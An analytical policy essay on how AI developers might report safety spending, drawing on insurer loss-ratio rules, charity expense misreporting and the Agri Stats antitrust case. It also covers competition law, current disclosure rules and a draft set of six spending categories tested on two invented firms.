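None of the premium estimates in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the economists accounted for how far below the minimum each insurer had been, they found that premiums fell in 2011, but the effect faded over the next two years. In the group market, which covers employers' plans, claims rose by about 2%. That estimate is imprecise, partly because the data combined small and large employers, whose plans have different minimums.

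The evidence that claims rose is stronger than the evidence that premiums did not fall. Premiums at the low-ratio insurers were already drifting down relative to the others before 2011 and continued to do so afterwards, so the economists could not tell whether the rule had contributed. Claims had also been drifting down, but they jumped when the rule took effect, which the earlier trend can't explain.

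Other parts of the law took effect at about the same time, such as the right of people under 26 to stay on their parents' plans. If these changes brought sicker customers to the low-ratio insurers, claims would have risen even without the spending ratio. Cicala and colleagues calculated that even if enrolment had grown by 20%, about the most their data allowed, new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the result. They considered that unlikely, since young adults usually cost less.

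Relabelling can explain only a small part of the increase. The economists left quality improvement out of their ratio because they had no figures for it before 2010, so costs relabelled as quality improvement could not have raised the ratio. Insurers might instead have relabelled administrative costs as claims. Those costs were about 13% of premiums in 2010 and fell by about 14% in the affected companies. Even if the whole fall came from relabelling, it would account for less than 2 of the 7.3 points.

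### Why a minimum share can raise spending

Suppose an insurer collects $100 per customer after taxes and fees and pays $72 in claims. Before the rule it had $28 left for administration and profit. With a minimum of 80%, it has three ways to comply:

- It can pay an $8 rebate, which leaves $20.
- It can cut the premium to $90, of which $72 is 80%. This leaves $18.
- It can let claims rise to $80, which also leaves $20.

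The insurer keeps the same amount whether it lets claims rise to $80 or pays the rebate. Keeping claims at $72 takes work, such as bargaining with hospitals over prices. The insurer pays for that work, but any savings below $80 go to customers as rebates, so it would do better to bargain less. Offering more generous coverage instead may also attract customers.

The minimum limits profit as a share of premiums, but not in dollars. An insurer at exactly 80% that pays $80 in claims collects $100 in premiums and keeps $20. If its claims rise to $88 and customers accept a premium of $110, it keeps $22. Economists have long studied the same problem in electricity companies whose regulators let them earn a return based on their costs.

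This extra spending doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health. If insurers bargained less, patients may have received the same treatment at a higher price. If insurers covered more of each bill, patients gained, but total medical spending may not have changed, because patients paid less themselves. Cicala and colleagues think both probably happened, but could not separate the two or judge whether the public was better off.

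According to official figures, insurers paid about $1.1 billion in rebates for 2011, half that amount for 2012 and a third of it for 2013. The government agency that runs the programme cites the rebates and the higher ratios as evidence of success, but rebates also shrink when insurers let their claims rise.

### Charities and a ratio that no law sets

US charities have a similar ratio but no legal minimum. They divide their expenses between programmes, administration and fundraising on a public form filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Many donors prefer charities that spend a large share on programmes. CFO (2007), a magazine for finance executives, reports that one watchdog group recommends a share of at least 65%.

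Among charities that received at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000, 37% reported no fundraising or special event costs, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. So did more than 18% of those that raised $5 million or more. Some may have relied on volunteers or one large gift, but the researchers thought such reasons could not explain so many reports of zero costs.

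Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, tested whether charities that reported zero fundraising costs were reporting falsely. Michelle Yetman describes the test in an interview in Byrne (2024), *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*. She and her co-authors checked these charities' websites to see whether they were raising funds. For a sample of charities, they also compared the public form with the audited accounts, and often found fundraising costs in the accounts that were missing from the form. They concluded that false reporting explained at least some of the zeros.

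Earlier research had linked donations and managers' pay to reported expenses, so the accountants then looked for a motive by estimating how much each charity stood to gain from a better ratio. Misreporting was more common where the gain was larger, which is consistent with deliberate manipulation but doesn't prove it in any single case.

*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) checked the costs more directly, by comparing the forms of charities that had hired telemarketing firms with state reports of what each firm had collected and kept. In 16% of cases, each covering one charity in one year, the charity reported no fundraising costs, and in another 20% it appeared to report too little.

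In their worked example, a telemarketer collects $25,000 and keeps $18,750. The charity should report the whole $25,000 as income and the fee as a fundraising cost, which gives it a programme share of 58%. If it records only the $6,250 it received, the share rises to 69% and passes the watchdog's 65% test, although the actual spending is the same.

Keating and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to a lack of accounting skill, because smaller charities and those with less sophisticated accounting were more likely to leave out the fee. Lack of skill and the motive that Krishnan and colleagues found could each explain some of the errors. A large AI developer would have enough accountants but little experience of measuring safety spending.

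The ratio can also change what charities do. CFO magazine reports that the American Heart Association added more printed material on quitting smoking and learning first aid to its fundraising walks. The material may well have helped people, and it also let the charity count part of the cost of the walks as programme spending. Its programme share rose from 73.2% in 2002 to 78.1% in 2005, though CFO doesn't report how much of the rise came from the printed material. An AI developer could similarly add a few safety tests to a large training run and report part of the run's cost as safety spending.

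Some charities lower their reported costs by moving them to another organisation. A children's hospital in Chicago reported no fundraising costs for 2004 because a separate foundation raised the money. The foundation spent almost $10 million to raise $17 million. This was legal, but anyone who judged the hospital by its own form would have been misled. An AI developer could similarly raise its safety share if an affiliate paid for its capability research.

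### If safety shares became targets

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research compute, including $60 million on safety, and investors or a government come to expect safety to make up 10%. The developer could move $40 million from capability research to safety, which is presumably what they want. It could also reclassify $40 million of preference training as safety. Or it could reclassify $400 million of training runs from research to product development, so that safety would be $60 million of $600 million, or 10%.

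A target could also make efficient safety work look bad. If a developer's evaluators cut the cost of a set of tests from $20 million to $10 million, and other researchers used the freed chips, safety's share of spending would fall from 6% to 5%. A developer near its target might keep the expensive method, much as an insurer below the minimum ratio has little reason to bargain down a hospital's prices.

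Higher targets, such as the one-third that Bengio and colleagues called for, would increase these pressures. Honest firms would also lose out to less careful ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game* complains that charities that report their costs accurately are at a similar disadvantage in competing for gifts.

Audits and tight definitions can limit the damage, and there is good evidence for this. Krishnan and colleagues found that charities with an outside accountant were less likely to misreport. Misreporting also became less likely after the accounting profession issued a new rule in 1998 on costs that serve both fundraising and programmes. Detailed disclosure may help too. Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* describes an experiment in which 189 charity directors watched managers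 more closely when the charity disclosed its expenses more clearly.

But an audit helps only if someone compares the audited figures with the published ones and can demand a correction. The charities whose accounts contradicted their public forms had paid for an audit. Yetman says the IRS rarely examines the forms, because charities owe no tax on them. Auditors can also miss errors. Nonprofit Accounting Basics describes an organisation that reported no fundraising costs despite having a part-time fundraiser and direct-mail appeals, and warns that people who use spending ratios trust auditors too much.

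Even a perfect audit would not have stopped insurers from meeting the required ratio by paying higher claims, because a hospital bill is a genuine claim even if the insurer could have negotiated a lower price. Similarly, the cost of a safety experiment that uses 10,000 chips when 1,000 would do is still safety spending by any sensible definition. An auditor who objected to it would have to judge how the developer should do its research, and would then be helping to decide the budget as well as checking the figures.

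## What the law allows and already requires

Health insurers report their spending because the law requires it. If AI developers set up a reporting scheme voluntarily, they would be competitors exchanging cost information, and competition law limits how they can do that.

### Why sharing costs can be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the obvious example, but a court can also strike down an agreement to exchange information if it harms competition more than it helps. Lawyers call this weighing of harms and benefits the rule of reason.

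Sharing cost figures can do harm because it helps a company predict what its rivals will do. Suppose a bakery sells a loaf for $5 and would like to charge $5.50, but fears that the bakery across the road will stay at $5. If it learns that the other bakery's costs have risen to $4.90 a loaf, it can guess that the other bakery will raise its price too. It can then raise its own price with little risk, even though neither bakery has promised the other anything.

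Employers can likewise use pay figures to avoid outbidding one another for staff. The Justice Department (2022) proposed a settlement requiring several poultry processors to stop exchanging information about workers' pay. Researchers' salaries are part of any safety budget, so a private survey that revealed pay per safety researcher would be uncomfortably similar to those exchanges.

AI developers could also use figures shared privately to compete less on safety. Suppose a developer devotes 10% of its research compute to safety, partly to attract cautious customers and staff. If it learns in confidence that its rivals devote 3%, it can cut its share to 5% and still be ahead. Customers never see the figures, so they have no reason to object.

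### What Agri Stats shared

The most detailed recent example is the US government's case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold it back to them in reports. The government sued in September 2023, and six states joined that November. The complaint and the government's later explanation of the settlement appear in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026).

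According to the complaint, Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems. It sent a specialist to each new subscriber for two to three weeks to match the subscriber's records to Agri Stats's categories. It then audited the data and converted it to common measures so processors with different accounting methods could compare themselves. The government says the participating chicken processors had at least 90% of the US market.

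The reports covered prices, production, costs, wages and profit margins, often for individual plants. A weekly sales report might show a processor that its price for a particular pack of chicken drumsticks ranked seventh among eight sellers. It also showed how much more the processor would have earned at the average price. Other reports counted the young breeding birds placed on farms, which let processors forecast rivals' chicken production about six months ahead.

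Agri Stats required subscribers to hand over complete data to receive any. It refused to sell its reports to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers, so a supermarket could not use them to find out whether it was paying more than other buyers.

### How processors allegedly identified one another

Agri Stats replaced plants' names with line numbers in its tables, but it also listed the companies and plants that had contributed data. Someone who knew the industry could recognise a plant from an unusual product or feature. Agri Stats also often reported figures to four decimal places, which made them easy to match across reports. A Tyson manager testified that once he had identified a plant on one page, he could look for the same number in other reports and find the rest of the plant's data.

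The government alleged that many processors did this routinely. Tyson held regular meetings to identify pork plants, a practice it called the "naming process", and a Butterball employee boasted of identifying companies in one turkey report with "100% certainty". According to the complaint, processors told Agri Stats staff about the practice, but Agri Stats did nothing to stop it.

A collector of AI safety figures could make the same mistake even if it published no names. If it reported that one unnamed developer had used 6.2% of its research compute on safety and 31.47% on serving free users, anyone who had seen the 31.47% figure in a company's accounts would know that the 6.2% figure was also that company's.

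### The defence and the evidence

Agri Stats denied the allegations. It asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, but the judge refused. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) adds that the company denied disclosing actual prices or production volumes, and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking studies that help companies cut costs. The company's president, Eric Scholer, told AP that Agri Stats had been "instrumental" in making the chicken industry more efficient.

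The benchmarking argument has some merit, because a processor that learns its plants waste more feed than its competitors' can fix the problem and charge less. The government replied that processors used the reports only to raise prices. Executives at Tyson and Smithfield testified that they knew of no time when their teams had used the sales data to lower a price.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, tested this statistically. He found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed was low as to lower one it showed was high. He would have expected the two rates to be about equal in a competitive market. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in 2019 in response to private lawsuits. Rysman also estimated that, after accounting for other influences, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when the processors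 stopped taking part.

Those estimates come from one side's expert, and no trial tested them. Other changes in the meat market around 2019 could have affected them. The evidence of how processors used the reports, which comes from testimony and internal emails, is stronger than the evidence of how much shoppers overpaid.

### The settlement

The Justice Department announced a settlement with Agri Stats on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to begin. Clough (2026) reported in September that the court had given final approval, in *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*. Agri Stats must end its sales reports. It can still report costs and production, but only as averages for the industry or for each quartile of plants, and it can no longer rank processors or reveal who contributed. It must also sell these reports to any interested US buyer. A monitor will check compliance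 for seven years.

The company admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay the states $350,000, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* called the settlement far too lenient, and one said it "legalizes meat price-fixing" as long as large retailers can see the data too. Processors have paid much more in private lawsuits. In November 2026 a federal judge in Illinois approved about $90 million in price-fixing settlements for turkey buyers, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*. AI developers would therefore risk lawsuits from customers as well as government enforcement.

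In explaining the settlement, the government listed the features that make an information exchange dangerous. A survey of safety spending would share some of them:

| Feature | Agri Stats' reports | A survey of safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject | Prices, output, costs and margins | Research priorities, though not prices |
| Fine detail | Single plants and products | A few broad headings |
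| Recent data | 6 to 13 days old in weekly reports, 30 to 60 days in monthly ones | Could be a year old |
| Reliable data | Audited, from company ledgers | Would also need an audit |
| One-sided access | Processors only | Could be open to everyone |

The row on reliability is awkward for developers because an audit that stops a company from misleading the public also assures its rivals that its figures are accurate. Common definitions let the public compare companies, but they also let companies monitor one another. Without both audits and common definitions, the figures would be useless, so developers would have to make the exchange safer in other ways, by using old data and broad headings and publishing the figures openly.

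### The former safety zone

For decades, US companies had a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of competition law, described it in a policy statement on health care. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five contributors, none of which accounted for more than 25% of the figure. Readers also had to be unable to work out any one contributor's data. Companies in other industries used the same numbers as a guide.

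Both agencies withdrew the statement in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted that none had appeared after the comment period closed in May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the replacement in July.

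The Agri Stats settlement is the best recent guide to what the government will accept. The table applies the settlement's limits, and those of the former safety zone, to the five invented developers from the discussion of G-FINDER. These developers spent $400 million, $300 million, $200 million, $80 million and $20 million on safety.

| Rule | Minimum contributors | Largest contributor's share | Minimum age of data | Do the five developers' sizes fit? |
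|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former safety zone | 5 | 25% | Over 3 months | No, the largest has 40% |
| Agri Stats' remaining reports, where a figure covers at least half of a market segment | 3 | 70% | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | Yes |
| New price categories at Agri Stats' subsidiary | 5 | 50% | None stated | Yes |

The 25% limit would be hard for AI developers to meet. If only five contribute, the largest can spend at most a third more than the average of the other four, and leading developers differ in size by much more than that. The settlement's limits are looser, but they bind only Agri Stats. A court could rule against another exchange that followed them, and WilmerHale warns that the settlement isn't general guidance.

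### The European rules

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on information exchange. Information counts as commercially sensitive if a company needs to protect it to keep or improve its position in the market. Some exchanges, such as telling rivals about future prices, are illegal whatever their effect. For others, the Commission looks at what was exchanged and what the market is like.

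The guidelines contain no equivalent of the five contributors or the 25%, and they don't set an age at which data become harmless. Figures that combine data from several companies are less of a concern if nobody can easily recognise an individual company in them.

European enforcers also have less to prove. They can act without proving a formal agreement when companies coordinate through an information exchange, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in connection with pricing software. Even a company that only listens can be at risk. If a rival reveals sensitive plans at a meeting, the Commission will presume that the others took them into account unless they publicly distance themselves or report the matter. A working group on safety categories would therefore need a strict agenda and a lawyer at its meetings.

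### Why small groups give themselves away

Publishing only totals hides each company's spending only if enough companies contribute. With two contributors, as in G-FINDER's figure for bacterial pneumonia and meningitis, each can learn the other's spending by subtracting its own from the total. With three, each can learn the other two's combined spending, which can still reveal a lot.

Suppose developer A spends $400 million on safety, B spends $150 million and C spends $50 million, and a collector publishes the total of $600 million. B can subtract its own $150 million to learn that A and C together spent $450 million. If B also knows that C is a small company that can't have spent more than $60 million, it can work out that A spent between $390 million and $450 million. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can calculate A's exactly. However many companies contribute, all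 but one of them can always combine their figures to calculate the remaining company's spending.

Statistical offices have a test for this problem. Let *T* be the total, *x*₁ the largest contribution and *x*₂ the second largest. The second-largest company knows that the largest spent at most *T* − *x*₂. That estimate is too high by exactly what the smaller companies spent, so the office withholds the total if

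*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁

where *p* is the margin of error the office wants to preserve. In the example, the smaller companies' spending is $50 million, or 12.5% of A's. An office that wanted a margin of 10% would publish the total, and one that wanted 15% would withhold it. The US Census Bureau uses a rule of this kind and keeps its value of *p* secret, because a reader who knew it could narrow the range further.

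The five invented developers pass this test easily, because the three smallest spent $300 million, or 75% of the largest developer's $400 million. The group still fails the former safety zone's 25% limit, which depends on the largest developer's share of the total and not on how closely a rival could estimate its figure.

Readers can often work out a withheld number from the published ones. Suppose a collector publishes $1 billion for all safety spending, $600 million for safety research and $250 million for evaluation work, but withholds the figure for security work because only two developers reported any. Readers can subtract to find that security came to $150 million, and each of the two developers can then subtract its own spending to find the other's. Statisticians therefore withhold another number or merge two headings. If the collector published a single figure of $400 million for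 evaluation and security, readers could not find the security total by subtraction.

Public statements weaken the protection too. If three developers report and one also publishes its own figure, each of the other two can work out the other's figure from the total, as if only two had reported. Outsiders can already make a rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, so any rival that joined a small survey with Anthropic would have to assume that readers could subtract Anthropic's part from the total.

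### Exchanging, publishing and agreeing on amounts

Developers could do four quite different things under the name of shared reporting, and the legal risk differs for each:

| Arrangement | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions only | Agreeing that rerunning old tests is evaluation work | Low, if no company uses the definitions to exclude rivals |
| Public disclosure by each firm | Each developer publishes last year's safety share | Fairly low for past figures, higher for plans |
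| Private exchange | A collector sends the developers a confidential comparison | Depends on detail, age and number of contributors |
| Agreement on amounts | All developers promise to spend at least 10% | High |

When a developer publishes its figures, customers, employees and investors get the same information its rivals do. This avoids the one-sidedness that made Agri Stats' reports so useful to processors. Omeed Assefi, who announced the settlement for the Justice Department, called it a "significant red flag" when companies hide information from the market but share it with their closest competitors.

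Publication isn't a complete defence. A chief executive who announced that the company would cut safety's share of its spending next year "if others do the same" would be inviting competitors to coordinate, and the European guidelines treat some public announcements as such invitations. Past spending is safer to publish than budgets or targets.

An agreed minimum for safety spending raises the antitrust risk because it also limits what developers can spend on everything else. If five developers agree to use at least 10% of their research compute on safety, each has agreed to use no more than 90% on improving its products. Enforcers could call that an agreement to limit innovation, and a safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers kept buildings safe.

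The legal status of a private exchange about safety spending is less clear. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens sharing technical threats, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model, to the cybersecurity exchanges that the agencies approved in 2014. It treats discussions of "training investment", release dates and the pace of innovation as legally riskier. Sharing a figure for safety's share of research compute would reveal something about training investment, because most of the rest goes to capability work.

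### The 2026 argument over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and suggested that the government consider exempting safety work from competition law. A few days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that he saw no need for an exemption.

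The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Amodei wanted competitors to coordinate their pace, which is much harder to defend than sharing information about threats. It isn't clear how far the talks between the three companies went. A Bloomberg report, relayed by Asianet Newsable, suggests they were about cooperation on safety and not a broader slowdown. But *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an AP article carried by ABC News, reports that OpenAI representatives said they had talked with rivals about pausing development.

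Accounts of the request also differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for safety measures. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Smaller companies fear that the leading AI developers will write rules that favor themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help those developers keep their advantage by letting them set standards for everyone else, according to the Greek site Infocom. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, similarly said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

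This fear applies to shared spending categories too. A large developer can afford staff to label every computing job by purpose, but a company of 50 people might struggle. If customers expected audited safety figures, the small company could lose sales even if its models were just as safe. Definitions that counted only work on the largest models would also make smaller firms look careless. Developers could reduce this problem by letting small companies help draft the categories and use a simpler form.

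Most competition experts who have commented doubt that an antitrust exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

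Several panel members recommended an existing procedure, the business review letter. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Developers could submit a draft survey that specifies the headings, the number of contributors and the delay before publication, and get an answer before exchanging any figures. The letter would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, but courts might find it persuasive.

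The exemption closest to becoming law would not help with spending figures, because a safety research budget isn't information about any of the threats it covers. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed it to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. According to Bloomberg's source, the proposal is now part of an annual defence bill.

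### What AI and accounting rules require

A law that required each developer to report would remove much of the legal uncertainty, since companies that file figures with a government because they must have not agreed anything with one another. The main rules require safety plans, tests and incident reports, and in one case adequate resources, but not spending figures:

| Rule | Are safety spending figures required? | Who could check them |
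|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No compulsory independent audit, but the state can penalise false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | A state oversight office |
| EU code of practice | No, but signatories must provide adequate resources | The European Commission's AI Office, by requesting information |
| White House accord | Not among the reported terms | An external auditor |
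| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not among the reported terms | Independent evaluators |
| Senate proposal by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Not among the reported terms | The Commerce Department, which would test models |
| US accounting standard ASU 2024-03 | No, but companies must split up research costs | The company's financial auditor |

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and use outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A similar New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

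California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that claimed to spend 20% of its compute on preventing catastrophes, when it spent 2%, might well break this rule. But it could defend itself by saying it defined safety work broadly, so the rule would be easier to enforce if the industry agreed on reporting categories.

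The EU code of practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to dealing with budgets. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources. It doesn't define "appropriate" as an amount or a share, or require companies to publish what they provided. The AI Office could ask for the figures when checking whether a company had kept the commitment, but it would then face the problems of units, bases and joint costs described earlier.

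In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, so an auditor would check spending figures only if a company asked it to.

Companies listed on US stock exchanges will have to publish more about their research costs under ASU 2024-03, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. For years beginning after 15 December 2026, they must split each main expense on the income statement into types such as employee pay, depreciation and amortisation, and describe the rest. For example, a listed developer that spends $10 billion on research and development might report $2.5 billion of pay, $1 billion of depreciation and $6.5 billion of other costs, mostly rented computing, in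 a note to its accounts.

None of those headings would show how much a developer spent on safety. They could still supply part of the calculation that Chan and colleagues' metrics make possible, since pay would be 25% of the research budget and compute most of the rest. The developer would then need to publish only the share of each that went to safety. Its financial auditor would already have checked the totals.

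### What embedded evaluators could check

Financial auditors can confirm that a company paid $6.5 billion for computing, but most could not judge whether an experiment was about safety. Embedded evaluators are better suited to judging experiments than to confirming payments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's proposal to give organisations such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, training processes and safety practices. OpenAI has promised to accept such evaluators too. These evaluators could check the purpose of individual projects, as GAO's auditors did for nanotechnology, and talk to the people running an experiment.

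Access to research systems doesn't automatically include payroll records, cloud contracts or the price of each chip-hour. An evaluator might be able to confirm that 6% of jobs were for safety but not how much they cost. Evaluators also need the company's permission to publish, as the redactions in METR's October report on Anthropic showed. A developer that wanted people to believe its safety figures could ask its embedded evaluators to check the classification and its financial auditor to check the amounts, and let both publish their conclusions.

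The same evaluation organisation might end up working inside several rival developers, which would raise the competition problem again. The government alleged that individual Agri Stats employees advised several competing processors at once, and that one account manager told Cargill how its turkey prices compared with other suppliers' at named supermarkets. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI in the spring and Anthropic in the autumn could do similar damage by casually mentioning how much compute a rival was using. Evaluation organisations would need a separate team for each developer and a rule against passing spending figures from one developer to another.

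## A draft set of categories, tested on two invented firms

Evaluators and auditors can check safety spending only against written categories, and the closest proposals so far cover only compute. Lifland (2026) suggests in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen use more categories. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, customers 19% and idle chips 7%. Non-capabilities research and misuse filters take 4% each, and the last 2% is customer use that the company also trains on.

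A spending report has to cover salaries, outside testers and security as well as compute. The six lines below illustrate how one might look. No developer uses them, and most of their rules come from the cases already described.

### Six lines and their hard cases

| Line | Definition | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Work whose main purpose is to make AI systems behave as intended, or to understand and reduce the harm they could do | An experiment to find out why a model lies | Using a model to design safer cars |
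| Evaluation work | Testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, by the firm or by outsiders it pays | Rerunning a test of weapons knowledge before a release | Testing which version customers prefer |
| Joint training | Training that serves safety and usefulness together, and any research that does the same | Training on human preferences | Training only on mathematics |
| Monitoring and safeguards in use | Running the systems that watch models at work or block harmful use | A filter that checks customers' requests for signs of weapons-making | Watching for slow or broken service |
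| Protection of model weights | The extra cost of stopping anyone, including a model, from copying the weights without permission | Hardware that limits who can read the weights | The chips that train and run the model |
| General company security | Security that any large company needs | Guards and encrypted laptops | Insurance against a cyberattack, which pays for damage but doesn't prevent it |

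A firm puts each dollar on only one line. All its other spending goes into a remainder, so the report adds up to the firm's total costs. General company security has its own line because much of it would otherwise probably end up under the protection of model weights, just as water-filter projects ended up under nanotechnology safety.

Each line has cases that two honest accountants could settle differently:

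- **Safety research:** Researchers build a tool for detecting lies, and product engineers later use it to fix ordinary faults. The original work stays under safety research, because the nanotechnology agencies' primary-purpose test applies when the firm spends the money. The engineers' later work goes into the remainder.
- **Evaluation work:** The safety team and the sales team both want to know how well a model finds flaws in software. The test counts if the firm's published safety policy requires it.
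- **Joint training:** Engineers repair coding exercises that a model could pass by cheating, which makes the model both more honest and better at coding. The cost of training on the repaired exercises is joint.
- **Monitoring and safeguards in use:** A filter blocks customers who try to train a rival model on the firm's answers. This mainly protects the business, so it goes under general company security.
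- **Protection of model weights:** A firm builds a restricted cluster for $2 billion, and an ordinary one would have cost $1.9 billion. It reports $100 million.
- **General company security:** Background checks on all staff belong here, but extra vetting for the few people with access to the weights belongs under weight protection.

Joint training also needs a rule about how much of a run counts, because a firm could add a few safety exercises to a large training run and report the whole run. Under this scheme, it reports only the share of the run that used exercises with a documented safety purpose. If a run costs $3 billion and 30% of its exercises qualify, the firm reports $900 million. It could still cheat by adding a token honesty check to every exercise, which is one reason not to treat the joint line as safety spending.

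### Two firms and 63 possible totals

Firm A and Firm B each have total costs of $10 billion a year:

| Millions of US dollars | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 300 | 500 |
| Evaluation work | 200 | 300 |
| Joint training | 900 | 200 |
| Monitoring and safeguards in use | 400 | 100 |
| Protection of model weights | 200 | 300 |
| General company security | 300 | 100 |
| **All six lines** | **2,300 (23%)** | **1,500 (15%)** |
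| Remainder | 7,700 | 8,500 |
| Total costs | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If both firms count only safety research, evaluation and weight protection, A reports 7% and B reports 11%. If they count all six lines, A reports 23% and B reports 15%, so the ranking reverses even though neither firm has changed what it does.

There are other choices besides these two, since a single total could include any of 63 combinations of the six lines. Firm A comes out ahead in 48 of them, Firm B in 11, and they tie in the other four. Either firm could therefore find a defensible definition that puts it ahead, though Firm A could do so more easily.

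The comparison depends mostly on how joint training is counted. A spends $700 million more on it than B, which outweighs B's lead on every line where B spends more. If the narrow definition of research, evaluation and weight protection is expanded to include a share of joint training, A overtakes B once that share exceeds 57%. Nobody knows the right percentage, and it could differ between the firms.

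Readers can see from the six lines, without having to settle this, that A spends more than half of its $2.3 billion on joint training and monitoring, while B spends more than half of its $1.5 billion on research and evaluation. Neither pattern proves that a firm is safer. A may simply have more customers to monitor, and B's research may be producing nothing useful.

Separate lines also make relabelling easier to see. If A moves $300 million from joint training to safety research, its narrow share rises from 7% to 10%, and a reader who sees only that share would probably credit the company with an improvement. With all six lines, the reader would also see that research had doubled, joint training had fallen by a third and the total had stayed at $2.3 billion, and would want to know what had moved.

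Firms would still advertise whichever total suited them, but a shared rule could at least require them to print the six lines beside any total they quote.

### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

Some experts think it is impossible to separate safety research cleanly from capabilities research, which would be a problem for a scheme with a "safety research" category. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper about tests presented as measures of safety, argues that safety properties are hard to distinguish from general capabilities because the two are intertwined. It also warns that this confusion lets people present work as safety research when it does no more for safety than for a model's other properties. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think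 the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capabilities.

Classifying work by the researchers' purpose is the easiest method to apply, but firms can claim a safety purpose for many kinds of work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) discusses research teams that might argue that their own motives are the purest, so their organisation must build strong AI before its competitors do. An accountant who accepted that argument could report all of the company's spending as safety research. The paper rejects the argument, and a spending scheme should not count work that makes a model more capable as safety research just because a careful firm is doing it.

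Another method is to look at effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* judges work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model safer without affecting its general abilities is a clear gain, but the benefit is much less certain if safety and general abilities rise together. *Safetywashing* applies a similar idea to safety tests by checking whether models' scores rise with their general capabilities and the compute used to train them. If they do, the test is largely measuring capability.

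For example, a firm might claim that a new training method raised a model's honesty score from 60 to 70. If other models of the same general ability also score about 70 without the method, the firm has only weak evidence of a safety gain separate from general ability. An auditor could use this comparison to question an entry under safety research. But the comparison doesn't help with most bookkeeping, because a firm has to classify its spending before it knows the results. Failed experiments have no gain to measure, and much interpretability work doesn't aim to raise a score. *Safetywashing* also cautions that a test isn't necessarily good just because it has a low correlation with capabilities.

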